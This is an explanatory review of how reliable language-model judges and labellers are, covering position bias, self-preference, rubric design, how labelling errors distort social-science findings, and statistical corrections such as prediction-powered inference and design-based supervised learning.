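Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders. It picks the same answer both times for 80 pairs, whichever comes first for 15, and whichever comes second for 5. Researchers summarise this in two ways:

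flip rate = pairs with a changed verdict / all pairs = 20 / 100 = 20%

position bias = | share of verdicts for the first answer − 0.5 | = | 110 / 200 − 0.5 | = 0.05

The second figure is lower because preferences for the first and second positions partly cancel out. If the judge had picked whichever answer came first for 10 pairs and whichever came second for another 10, its position bias would be 0, but a fifth of its verdicts would still depend on the order.

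The usual remedy is to run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times. This doubles the number of judgments. It also turns verdicts that change with the order into ties, so it removes the unfair advantage without showing which answer is better.

#### Newer judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges across about 541,000 judgements. Their benchmarks included MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of human preferences, and JudgeBench, which has questions with one objectively correct answer.

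| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Kappa with human preferences, MT-Bench | Kappa with correct answers, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Newer models have replaced all of these, and the researchers switched off built-in reasoning, which may have lowered some scores. The judges scored similarly on human preferences but very differently on correct answers, so a good result on one kind of grading is weak evidence of a good result on the other. Progress is also clearest on correct answers. In *JudgeBench* (2024), GPT-4o scored 56.6% with a widely used judging prompt, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 matched 95.6% of the labels in the newer test. GPT-4o reached 66.7% in that newer test, so some of the gain comes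 from differences in procedure.

The 21 judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench pairs, but their kappa scores were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which kappa corrects for. Chance can explain only part of the gap, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. The percentages also exclude pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa figures apparently include them.

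Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a low position-bias figure of 0.041 on MT-Bench. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare news summaries, it chose the second summary both times in 794 of the 908 cases where the order affected its verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to name a winner for 1,200 pairs of summaries. Swapping the order reversed 24% of the verdicts of GPT-OSS-120b, the most consistent of the four, and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's. Summaries of the same article are often close in quality, so the order can affect more verdicts. Even when a judge has a low figure on a published benchmark, its users therefore still need to test it by swapping the answers in their own data.

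Answer length seems to affect verdicts less than it did. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.01 or lower. This is a weaker test than Zheng and colleagues' padded lists, because it uses ordinary answers, which may differ in quality as well as length.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

A model that often picks its own answers may simply write better ones. To rule this out, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks in which a program knows whether an answer meets a criterion. They looked only at failures and calculated

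self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that a judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A judge that passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. On the constraints from IFEval, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically reliable for only two. On code, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. Its verdicts were right 97% of the time, so it passed very few of other models' failures, and a few mistakes about its own programs were enough to produce a very high ratio.

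Such results could also arise because a model that overlooks a bug while writing a program may overlook it again while grading, whoever wrote the program. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this using questions that the judge had answered badly. They measured how often the judge preferred its own bad answer to a better one, and how often it preferred another model's equally bad answer to the same question. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

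On a reading test, for example, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answers about 35% of the time, but only 6.5 percentage points of that remained after the control. Llama 3.1 8B was less likely to choose its own wrong answers than those of other models. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies and found that uncertainty about hard questions accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference on average. Most of the judge models they used were small or old.

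Some real self-preference probably remains. Pombal and colleagues report that it persisted after they accounted for difficulty and was strongest when judges compared two answers directly. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 rated its own answers about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did, which could change the ranking of closely matched models. A majority vote among judges from different developers reduced the bias but did not remove it.

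### Ranking answers by how well they follow instructions

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 22 judges assess instruction following, using 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. A single model wrote all eight answers to each instruction, so that differences in style between models would not influence the ranking.

People supplied most of the labels. The researchers recruited 22 college students, and two of them separately decided whether each answer met each constraint, while a third person made spot checks and settled differences. Where a checking program already existed, the researchers used it instead of the students. They ranked one answer above another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more. For example, if answer A kept the word limit but missed the requested tone, and answer B did the reverse, they left the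 pair unranked. Two people reviewed each ranked pair, and the researchers kept the 71% on which both confirmed the order.

Most earlier tests asked a judge only to pick a winner. During training, however, a model often produces several answers to one prompt, and the method rewards each according to how it compares with the rest. A judge that recognises the best answer but muddles the other seven would give poor guidance. Wen and colleagues therefore scored whole rankings with Kendall's tau, which, if there are no ties, is

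tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

| Judge, checking each constraint | Tau | F1 for constraints met | F1 for constraints broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.525 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.238 | 0.85 | 0.34 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.609 would mean that about 80% of pairs were in the right order, and a tau of 0.755 about 88%. The judges' weakness is spotting violations. The answers met about 75% of all constraints, so a judge that always said "met" would get an F1 of roughly 0.85 for constraints met and 0 for constraints broken. Llama-3.3-70B's F1 for constraints met was no better than that judge's.

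The human figure comes from the same procedure of two readers and an inspector, so it represents a small team rather than one person. Newer models have since replaced all the judges in the table, and today's best may have closed the gap. But the judges did worse when stronger models had written the answers, probably because the remaining faults were harder to see, so better judges may also have harder answers to grade.

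### The same verdict for different reasons

Companies that use a judge model to audit their software often check the judge by running it again. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) examined what this check can miss. Four models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements from invented employee profiles. The same models then judged every text 90 times against yes-or-no questions, at a temperature of 0, and gave a reason for each verdict.

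The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. To compare the reasons, Shergadwala extracted the main evidence from each, such as a number or a quotation, grouped equivalent evidence together, and calculated the share of runs in the largest group:

| Question | Runs with the commonest reason |
|---|---|
| Does the review mention at least two project examples? | 96% |
| Is the headline a punchy slogan? | 83% |
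| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35% |
| Does the review have at most 200 words? | 19% |

The last row shows that a consistent verdict can be wrong. If a review has 210 words and the judge counts 185, 192 and 178 on three runs, it approves the review every time. The study did not measure how often this happened, because it had no correct answers to compare with. A wrong count can still lead to the right verdict when a text is far below the limit.

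When a question is about style, it is less worrying that a judge gives different reasons on different runs. An action-oriented statement may contain several strong verbs, so a judge that cites "lead" on one run and "transform" on the next can be right both times. The 99% consistency is also less impressive because many of the questions had high pass rates, and a judge that approves nearly everything will rarely contradict itself. The judges, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are out of date.

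Norman and colleagues' tests also support the warning about repeated verdicts. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability across repeated runs (0.992) but also the largest position bias.

Shergadwala recommends using a program for any check that a program can do. The choice of grader can make a large difference. In Harada and colleagues' results, a judge model passed 65.7% of the answers to prompts with ten instructions, while a program passed only 21.3%.

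### Narrow, explicit criteria

Defenders of judge models reply that many failures come from vague questions, and that a judge does better with a list of specific criteria. *IF-RewardBench* supports them. Every general-purpose model tested in both formats ranked answers better by checking constraints than by comparing whole answers. For Gemini 3 Flash, tau was 0.572 with the list and 0.513 without it. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it was 0.395 with the list and 0.288 without it. This test somewhat favored the list, because the correct rankings came from the same constraints.

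Specific criteria can also bring a judge close to human graders. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists and a judge model applied the same fixed criteria to records of what AI agents had done. Their scores matched exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 items. When they disagreed, the model most often gave full marks where the psychologists gave half. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that including examples and context in the criteria raised agreement between models and people, while more complex criteria tended to lower it.

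Giving the judge a list of criteria does not remove its biases. Self-preference appeared even when a program could verify the criteria. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering the criteria changed the top answer chosen by the judge with the least position bias for 21% to 38% of prompts, depending on the dataset.

Clarifying the criteria may also make judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, gave five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5, the guidelines that people had used to rate news summaries. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. Agreement among the judges, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.58 to 0.65, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. On two other datasets, the rewriting had no clear effect on either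 kind of agreement.

This seems to contradict Nakamura and colleagues, whose clearer codebook raised agreement between models and people. The results may differ because their human coders relabelled the texts under the new rules, while Han and Kim compared the judges with ratings that experts had made under the old guidelines. Han and Kim's judges could therefore have followed the new wording perfectly without agreeing more with the experts. A team that lets a model rewrite its grading criteria needs people to grade a sample by the new version.

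Even perfectly clear criteria may not determine which answer is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to a question about getting to a campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single option in at most 12 words. Each meets two of the four criteria, so the better reply depends on the weight of each criterion, which the list does not give.

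One experiment tested how judges handle conflicting criteria by telling six small open models which of two answers had won on each criterion. If each answer was ahead on something, the models had to declare the result undetermined, and they were expressly told not to go by the majority of criteria. With reasoning switched off, the models still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts, although they made no mistakes when one answer was at least as good as the other on every criterion. Models with reasoning switched on almost never broke the rule.

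But reasoning cannot supply a missing rule. GPT-6.1 Sol read the answers themselves with no instructions about trade-offs, and in 29.8% of 400 conflicts between criteria it picked a winner without stating its assumptions. Whoever writes the criteria can prevent this by weighting or ranking them, or by telling the judge to report the conflict and leave the choice to a person.

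## When labelling errors change a study's conclusions

A model that labels most texts correctly can still distort a comparison between groups, such as two parties, if it makes more mistakes on one of them. In a test of 2,361 comparisons, which used models that have since been superseded, labels from even the best model led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Human labels for a random sample of the texts can correct the estimates, but the corrected estimates are less precise, so a study can miss real differences.

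### How errors distort a percentage

Two rates describe a model's errors on a yes-or-no label. Sensitivity is the share of texts in the category that the model finds, and specificity is the share of other texts that it correctly leaves out. If p is the true share of texts in the category, then

measured share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first part counts the texts the model was right to include, and the second counts its false alarms.

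Suppose a model looks for sentences in press releases that criticise a named rival. These make up 20% of Party A's sentences and 10% of Party B's. The model's sensitivity is 0.85 for both parties.

| | True share | Calculation | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A, specificity 0.90 | 20% | 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.10 | 25.0% |
| Party B, specificity 0.90 | 10% | 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.10 | 17.5% |
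| Party B, specificity 0.82 | 10% | 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.18 | 24.7% |

When the error rates are the same for both parties, both shares come out too high and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. In general, equal error rates multiply the true gap by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.75 here. The gap cannot change direction if the model does better than chance, but a study may fail to detect it. With 200 sentences from each party, the gap would typically be 2.8 standard errors from zero with correct labels but only 1.8 with the model's labels, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96.

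The last row shows a worse case, in which Party B might often complain about "politicians" in general. The codebook excludes these complaints, but the model sometimes counts them, which lowers its specificity for Party B to 0.82 and almost eliminates the gap between the parties. The model still labels about 86% of the sentences correctly if there are equal numbers from each party. If its specificity for Party B fell just below 0.817, Party B would appear to criticise its rivals more than Party A does. If both parties actually criticised their rivals in 10% of sentences, the unequal error rates in this row would create a false gap of about 7 percentage points.

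The same arithmetic applies to judge models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. A model that answers half the questions correctly would score 60% with this judge. The judge overstates accuracy below 75% and understates it above that, so good and bad models look more alike than they are.

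### How often model labels led to wrong conclusions

Baumann and colleagues measured how often labelling errors change a finding. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including judging the ideology of tweets and sorting survey answers by topic. Eighteen models with at least 1 billion parameters labelled the texts, using five to seven prompts per task and producing 13 million labels.

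Each of the 2,361 hypotheses divided a collection in two and asked whether a category was more common in one part. For example, do Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones? About half the divisions used recorded facts such as the author's gender, and the others used keywords, such as whether a tweet mentioned Trump. The researchers ran the same regression on the human labels and on each model's labels. They counted three kinds of wrong conclusion: a significant difference that the human labels did not show, a missed difference, and a significant difference in the opposite direction. The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

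risk = (false positive rate + miss rate + reversal rate) / 2

| Labels from | Overall risk | False positives | Misses | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Random choice of labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

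Larger models missed and reversed fewer real differences but produced about as many false positives as the smallest model. Random labels rarely produce a false positive because they make all groups look alike. The models' high false positive rates therefore suggest that their mistakes were often related to the groups being compared, as in the example of Party B.

The models were also poor at estimating the size of differences. When GPT-4o correctly found a difference, its estimate was off by about 40% on average, and only 2.7% of these estimates were within 10% of the correct size.

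Some of the wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound. If the human labels gave a p-value of 0.06 and the model's gave 0.04, the two estimated effects might be nearly identical, but the comparison would count as a false positive. Baumann and colleagues report that allowing for uncertainty in the human results left their estimates largely unchanged. However, they removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so the labelling task was easier than in most projects.

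The models could write at most 20 tokens, which left no room to reason, and newer models would probably do better. But the gains from size had already slowed. The Llama models' risk fell by nearly 14 percentage points from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, but by only 5 from 8 billion to 70 billion.

#### What predicted a wrong conclusion

Mistakes were most common near the threshold for statistical significance. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' false positive rate approached 70%. The risk of a mistake also varied by task, from as low as 5% for detecting humour to above 65% for some models on ideology and the framing of issues.

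More accurate labels lowered the risk but did not remove it. On one task, some labels had an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Baumann and colleagues tried to predict wrong conclusions from the task, the model, its accuracy, the prompt style and the statistical result, but these factors together explained only 15% of the variation. Accuracy accounted for about 8% of the explained variation, and prompt style for about 0.1%. A better prompt can still help by raising accuracy, which the analysis counted separately. So a researcher can't tell from an accuracy score alone whether a particular finding is reliable.

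The risk also did not correlate significantly with agreement between human annotators. This is weak evidence, because many tasks had perfect agreement after the researchers removed disputed texts, which left little variation to study.

#### Searching for a result

Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68.3%.

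These figures partly reflect the number of combinations tried. Eighteen models with at least five prompts each give at least 90 combinations. If each combination had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would give a false positive for about 99% of hypotheses. Restricting the choice to the seven best models, which a reviewer would probably accept, lowered the actual figure from 94.4% to 69.7%. Many combinations also gave the right answer, so a reader who sees only one combination cannot tell whether the researcher picked it for its result.

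Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers publicly commit to a model and prompt in advance, or report the results from every combination they tried. They also reviewed 93 papers on using models to label social science texts. Of the 85 that recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, more than half did not address validation.

### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know a model's sensitivity and specificity, they can solve the earlier formula for the true share:

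p = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Party B, the formula gives (0.247 + 0.82 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.82 − 1) = 0.067 / 0.67, or 10%, which is correct. But the error rates have to be Party B's own. With Party A's specificity of 0.90, the formula gives 19.6% for Party B, and the two parties again look almost the same.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how correcting for a judge model's errors can produce a wrong ranking of the models it grades. Two judges marked answers to biology questions from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge, Mistral Large, was poor at marking Gemma's answers, with a sensitivity + specificity − 1 of only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. The other judge had a similar gap. A correction that used one set of error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high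 confidence. Fiedler recommends checking that the error rates are similar for everything being compared before reusing one set to save money.

### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers can also correct the average directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that works for any source of predictions, including a language model. Experts label a random sample, and the model labels both the sample and the remaining texts. Then

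estimate = average model label on the remaining texts − average of (model label − expert label) in the sample

Suppose experts label a random sample of 500 of Party B's sentences, and only the model labels the other 10,000. The model flags 24.7% of the 10,000. In the sample, it flags 123 sentences and the experts flag 50, so its rate is 14.6 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 24.7 − 14.6 = 10.1%.

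The sample has to be random because the correction uses the model's average error on it to estimate the average error on the other 10,000 sentences. If the experts labelled only the clearest sentences, they would find too few mistakes and correct too little. The model's labels must also be independent of the sample. A researcher who has rewritten a prompt until it worked well on those 500 sentences needs a fresh sample for the correction.

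#### The cost in precision

The corrected estimate is uncertain mainly because it depends on a small sample. With n expert labels and N other texts, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (model label − expert label) / n + variance of model labels / N)

Labelling more texts with the model reduces only the second part, which is usually small already. A more accurate model reduces the first part because its labels differ from the experts' less often.

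If the model makes many mistakes, this correction can be less precise than ignoring the model and using only the expert labels. A later version avoids this by giving the model's labels a weight, λ:

estimate = average expert label in the sample + λ × (average model label on the remaining texts − average model label in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the model. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula for the best weight. They also prove that the original method is more precise in large samples than solving for p from the error rates. Applying their formulas to Party B gives these margins, with 500 expert labels and 10,000 other sentences:

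| Method | Sensitivity 0.85, specificity 0.82 | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | ±2.6 points | ±2.6 points |
| Solving for p from the error rates | ±5.1 | ±1.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.6 | ±1.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±2.3 | ±1.3 |

The weaker model's uncorrected labels would have a margin of only ±0.8 points, but around an estimate of 24.7% instead of 10%.

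Even with the best weight, the weaker model's 10,000 labels add about as much precision as 130 more expert labels would. The better model's labels add about as much as 1,400 would. A correction makes a biased model safe to use for this kind of estimate, but the model must also be accurate to save much human work.

### Design-based supervised learning

The correction that Egami and colleagues developed, design-based supervised learning, also works for regressions, which social scientists use to relate a label to several characteristics at once. It has four steps:

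1. Experts label a sample in which every text had a known, non-zero chance π of selection. The chances may differ between texts.
2. The researcher divides the collection into several groups. For each group, a statistical program learns to predict the expert label from the model's label and other information about the text, using only expert-labelled texts outside that group. Its prediction is g.
3. Each text gets a corrected label:

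   corrected label = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Y is the expert label, and R is 1 if the experts labelled the text and 0 if they did not. The researcher then runs the regression on the corrected labels.

Suppose experts would label a sentence 1, the model's prediction g is 0.3, and the sentence's probability π of being sampled for expert labelling is 0.05. If the sentence is not sampled, its corrected label is 0.3. If it is sampled, the corrected label is 0.3 + 20 × 0.7 = 14.3. The average of these values, weighted by the chance of each, is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 14.3 = 1, the correct label, although neither value makes sense as a label on its own. This works for any prediction g, however poor, so the model's errors do not bias the regression in large samples. Very small values of π make some corrected labels very large, which reduces precision.

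Egami and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 bills from the US Congress, estimating how the sponsor's chamber, party and ideology related to whether a bill was about the economy. Using GPT-3's labels directly gave biased results, while the corrected labels gave little bias and confidence intervals that contained the right answer about as often as they should. When half the bills were about the economy, the correction also reduced the typical error by 14% compared with using the expert labels alone. The reduction was 31% when GPT-3's prompt included five solved examples.

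They also estimated the share of texts in each category in 17 other datasets, using 100 expert labels and Flan-UL2, another old model. For misinformation, the model was right 78% of the time, but the uncorrected estimate was off by 9 percentage points. The estimate's 95% confidence intervals contained the true share less than 1% of the time, compared with 96% after correction. The typical error was 4.3 points with the correction and 5.0 with expert labels alone. For toxic language, where the model was right only 57% of the time, the correction barely improved on expert labels alone (4.9 points against 5.0).

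### Corrections that hide real differences

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human labels to avoid wrong conclusions. Replacing the model's labels with human ones wherever those were available left false positive rates of 30% to 38%. Design-based supervised learning lowered these rates substantially. Confidence-driven inference, a related method in which people label more of the texts the model seems likely to get wrong, reduced them to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels.

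However, these corrections raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points over the uncorrected mixture. Much of this increase is unavoidable, because an analysis with uncorrected labels detects some real differences only because those labels make the results look more certain than they are. Small samples also often miss real differences. If experts label 100 sentences from each party and the researcher uses only those labels, a real gap between 20% and 10% will fail to reach significance about half the time.

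On average, the best method was to use 1,000 human labels and ignore the model, though even this gave the wrong conclusion about 20% of the time. Using human labels alone kept false positives to around 10% with only 100 labels. These results are less favourable to corrections than those of Egami and colleagues. One reason may be that some of the collections were so small that people had labelled up to 70% of the texts, which left the model little to add. Someone with 1,000 human labels and 500,000 speeches might gain more from a correction, especially with a better model.

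Baumann and colleagues suggest combining human and model labels without a correction when missing a real difference would be worse than reporting a false one. That may be reasonable for choosing what to study next, but a false positive rate above 30% is far too high for a published finding.

### Testing whether a model may replace a person

People who need every label to be right, not just the totals, have to decide whether the model is good enough to replace a human annotator. The alternative annotator test by Calderon and colleagues sets aside each human annotator in turn and compares that annotator with the model.

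For each text, the researcher counts how many of the other people agree with the model, and how many agree with the person set aside. Let ρ_model be the share of texts on which the model does at least as well as that person, and ρ_person the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. (Ties count towards both.) The model wins against that person if a statistical test supports

ρ_model > ρ_person − ε

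where ε is the allowance for people costing more. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The researcher adjusts for having run several tests, and the model passes if it wins against at least half the people.

The size of the allowance can decide the result. If an expert does better than the model on 15 of 100 texts, the model does better on 10, and they tie on 75, then ρ_model is 0.85 and ρ_person is 0.90. The model clearly wins with an allowance of 0.2, but not with 0.1. A model that passes against experts is therefore good enough for its price, but may still be somewhat worse than they are.

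Calderon and colleagues tested six models, all now superseded, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Success also depended on the question. The models that could process images rated pictures of skin lesions, and they passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape. A researcher whose codebook has several questions should test the model on each.

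#### When different people label different texts

The original test requires the same people to label every text, which is often impractical. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, introduced a version that needs only three human labels per text, from anyone. It repeatedly draws a random set of texts with their human labels and replaces one label for each text with the model's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The allowed loss is

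0.1 × (1 − alpha among people)

If agreement among human labellers has an alpha of 0.60, it is allowed to fall to 0.56 when the model's labels are added. The model passes if the drop stays within the limit in more than 95% of the draws. About 100 texts are often enough for this test.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, from small open ones to Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of 201 combinations when told to reason step by step, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. The 47% is probably slightly too high, since a model with several attempts has more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. No model passed on a dataset about loneliness, even though people agreed almost perfectly on it (0.90), so ambiguity cannot explain the failure.

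One image dataset had known correct answers, so the test itself could be checked. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test means little when human annotators hardly agree, because adding a poor annotator barely lowers their agreement. In simulations, a model that chose labels at random sometimes passed when alpha among the human annotators was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, and five of their own datasets fell below that threshold.

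Baumann and colleagues found that models could pass the original test and still lead to wrong conclusions. A researcher comparing two parties therefore also needs to correct for labelling errors, or at least check the error rates for each party separately.

### Texts without a single right label

All these corrections take the expert's label as the truth, but Nakamura and colleagues object that some texts, which tend to divide people and models alike, have no single right label. The range they propose reporting instead is called ambiguity-aware bounds. Let A be 1 for an ambiguous text and 0 for a clear one, and let Ŷ be the label a person or model gave it. Then

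lowest share = average of (1 − A) × Ŷ

highest share = average of (1 − A) × Ŷ + A

The lower estimate counts every ambiguous text as 0, and the higher estimate counts them all as 1. If 200 of 1,000 sentences clearly criticise a rival and 150 are ambiguous, the share that criticise a rival is between 20% and 35%.

Nobody can review every sentence in a large collection for ambiguity, so Nakamura and colleagues estimate it. Several models label all the texts, and their disagreement gives a first guess, Â, about which ones are ambiguous. The researcher then reviews a random sample and adjusts the guess:

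adjusted A = Â + (S / probability of being sampled) × (A − Â)

S is 1 for texts in the sample and 0 for the others. Design-based supervised learning makes the same adjustment to labels. The adjustment keeps the estimated limits right on average even if disagreement between models predicts ambiguity poorly.

A range like this can leave a comparison undecided. Suppose the share is between 20% and 35% for Party A and between 10% and 22% for Party B. Party A's share could then be anywhere from 25 points higher than Party B's to 2 points lower. That range is probably too wide, because its extremes assume that ambiguous sentences count as criticism for one party but not for the other. If the researcher applies the same reading to both, the gap is 10 points when no ambiguous sentences count as criticism and 13 when they all do.

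The basic version of the method also assumes that every clear text has the right label. This is a strong assumption, though Nakamura and colleagues describe a way to relax it. In their own data, the average model contradicted all three human coders on about 5 or 6 of every 100 texts. The method also relies on the researcher to judge which texts are ambiguous. Missing some makes the range too narrow, so they advise counting a text as ambiguous whenever another reading is defensible. If a large part of the collection is ambiguous by that standard, the range may be too wide to be useful, and the researcher will have to clarify the codebook.
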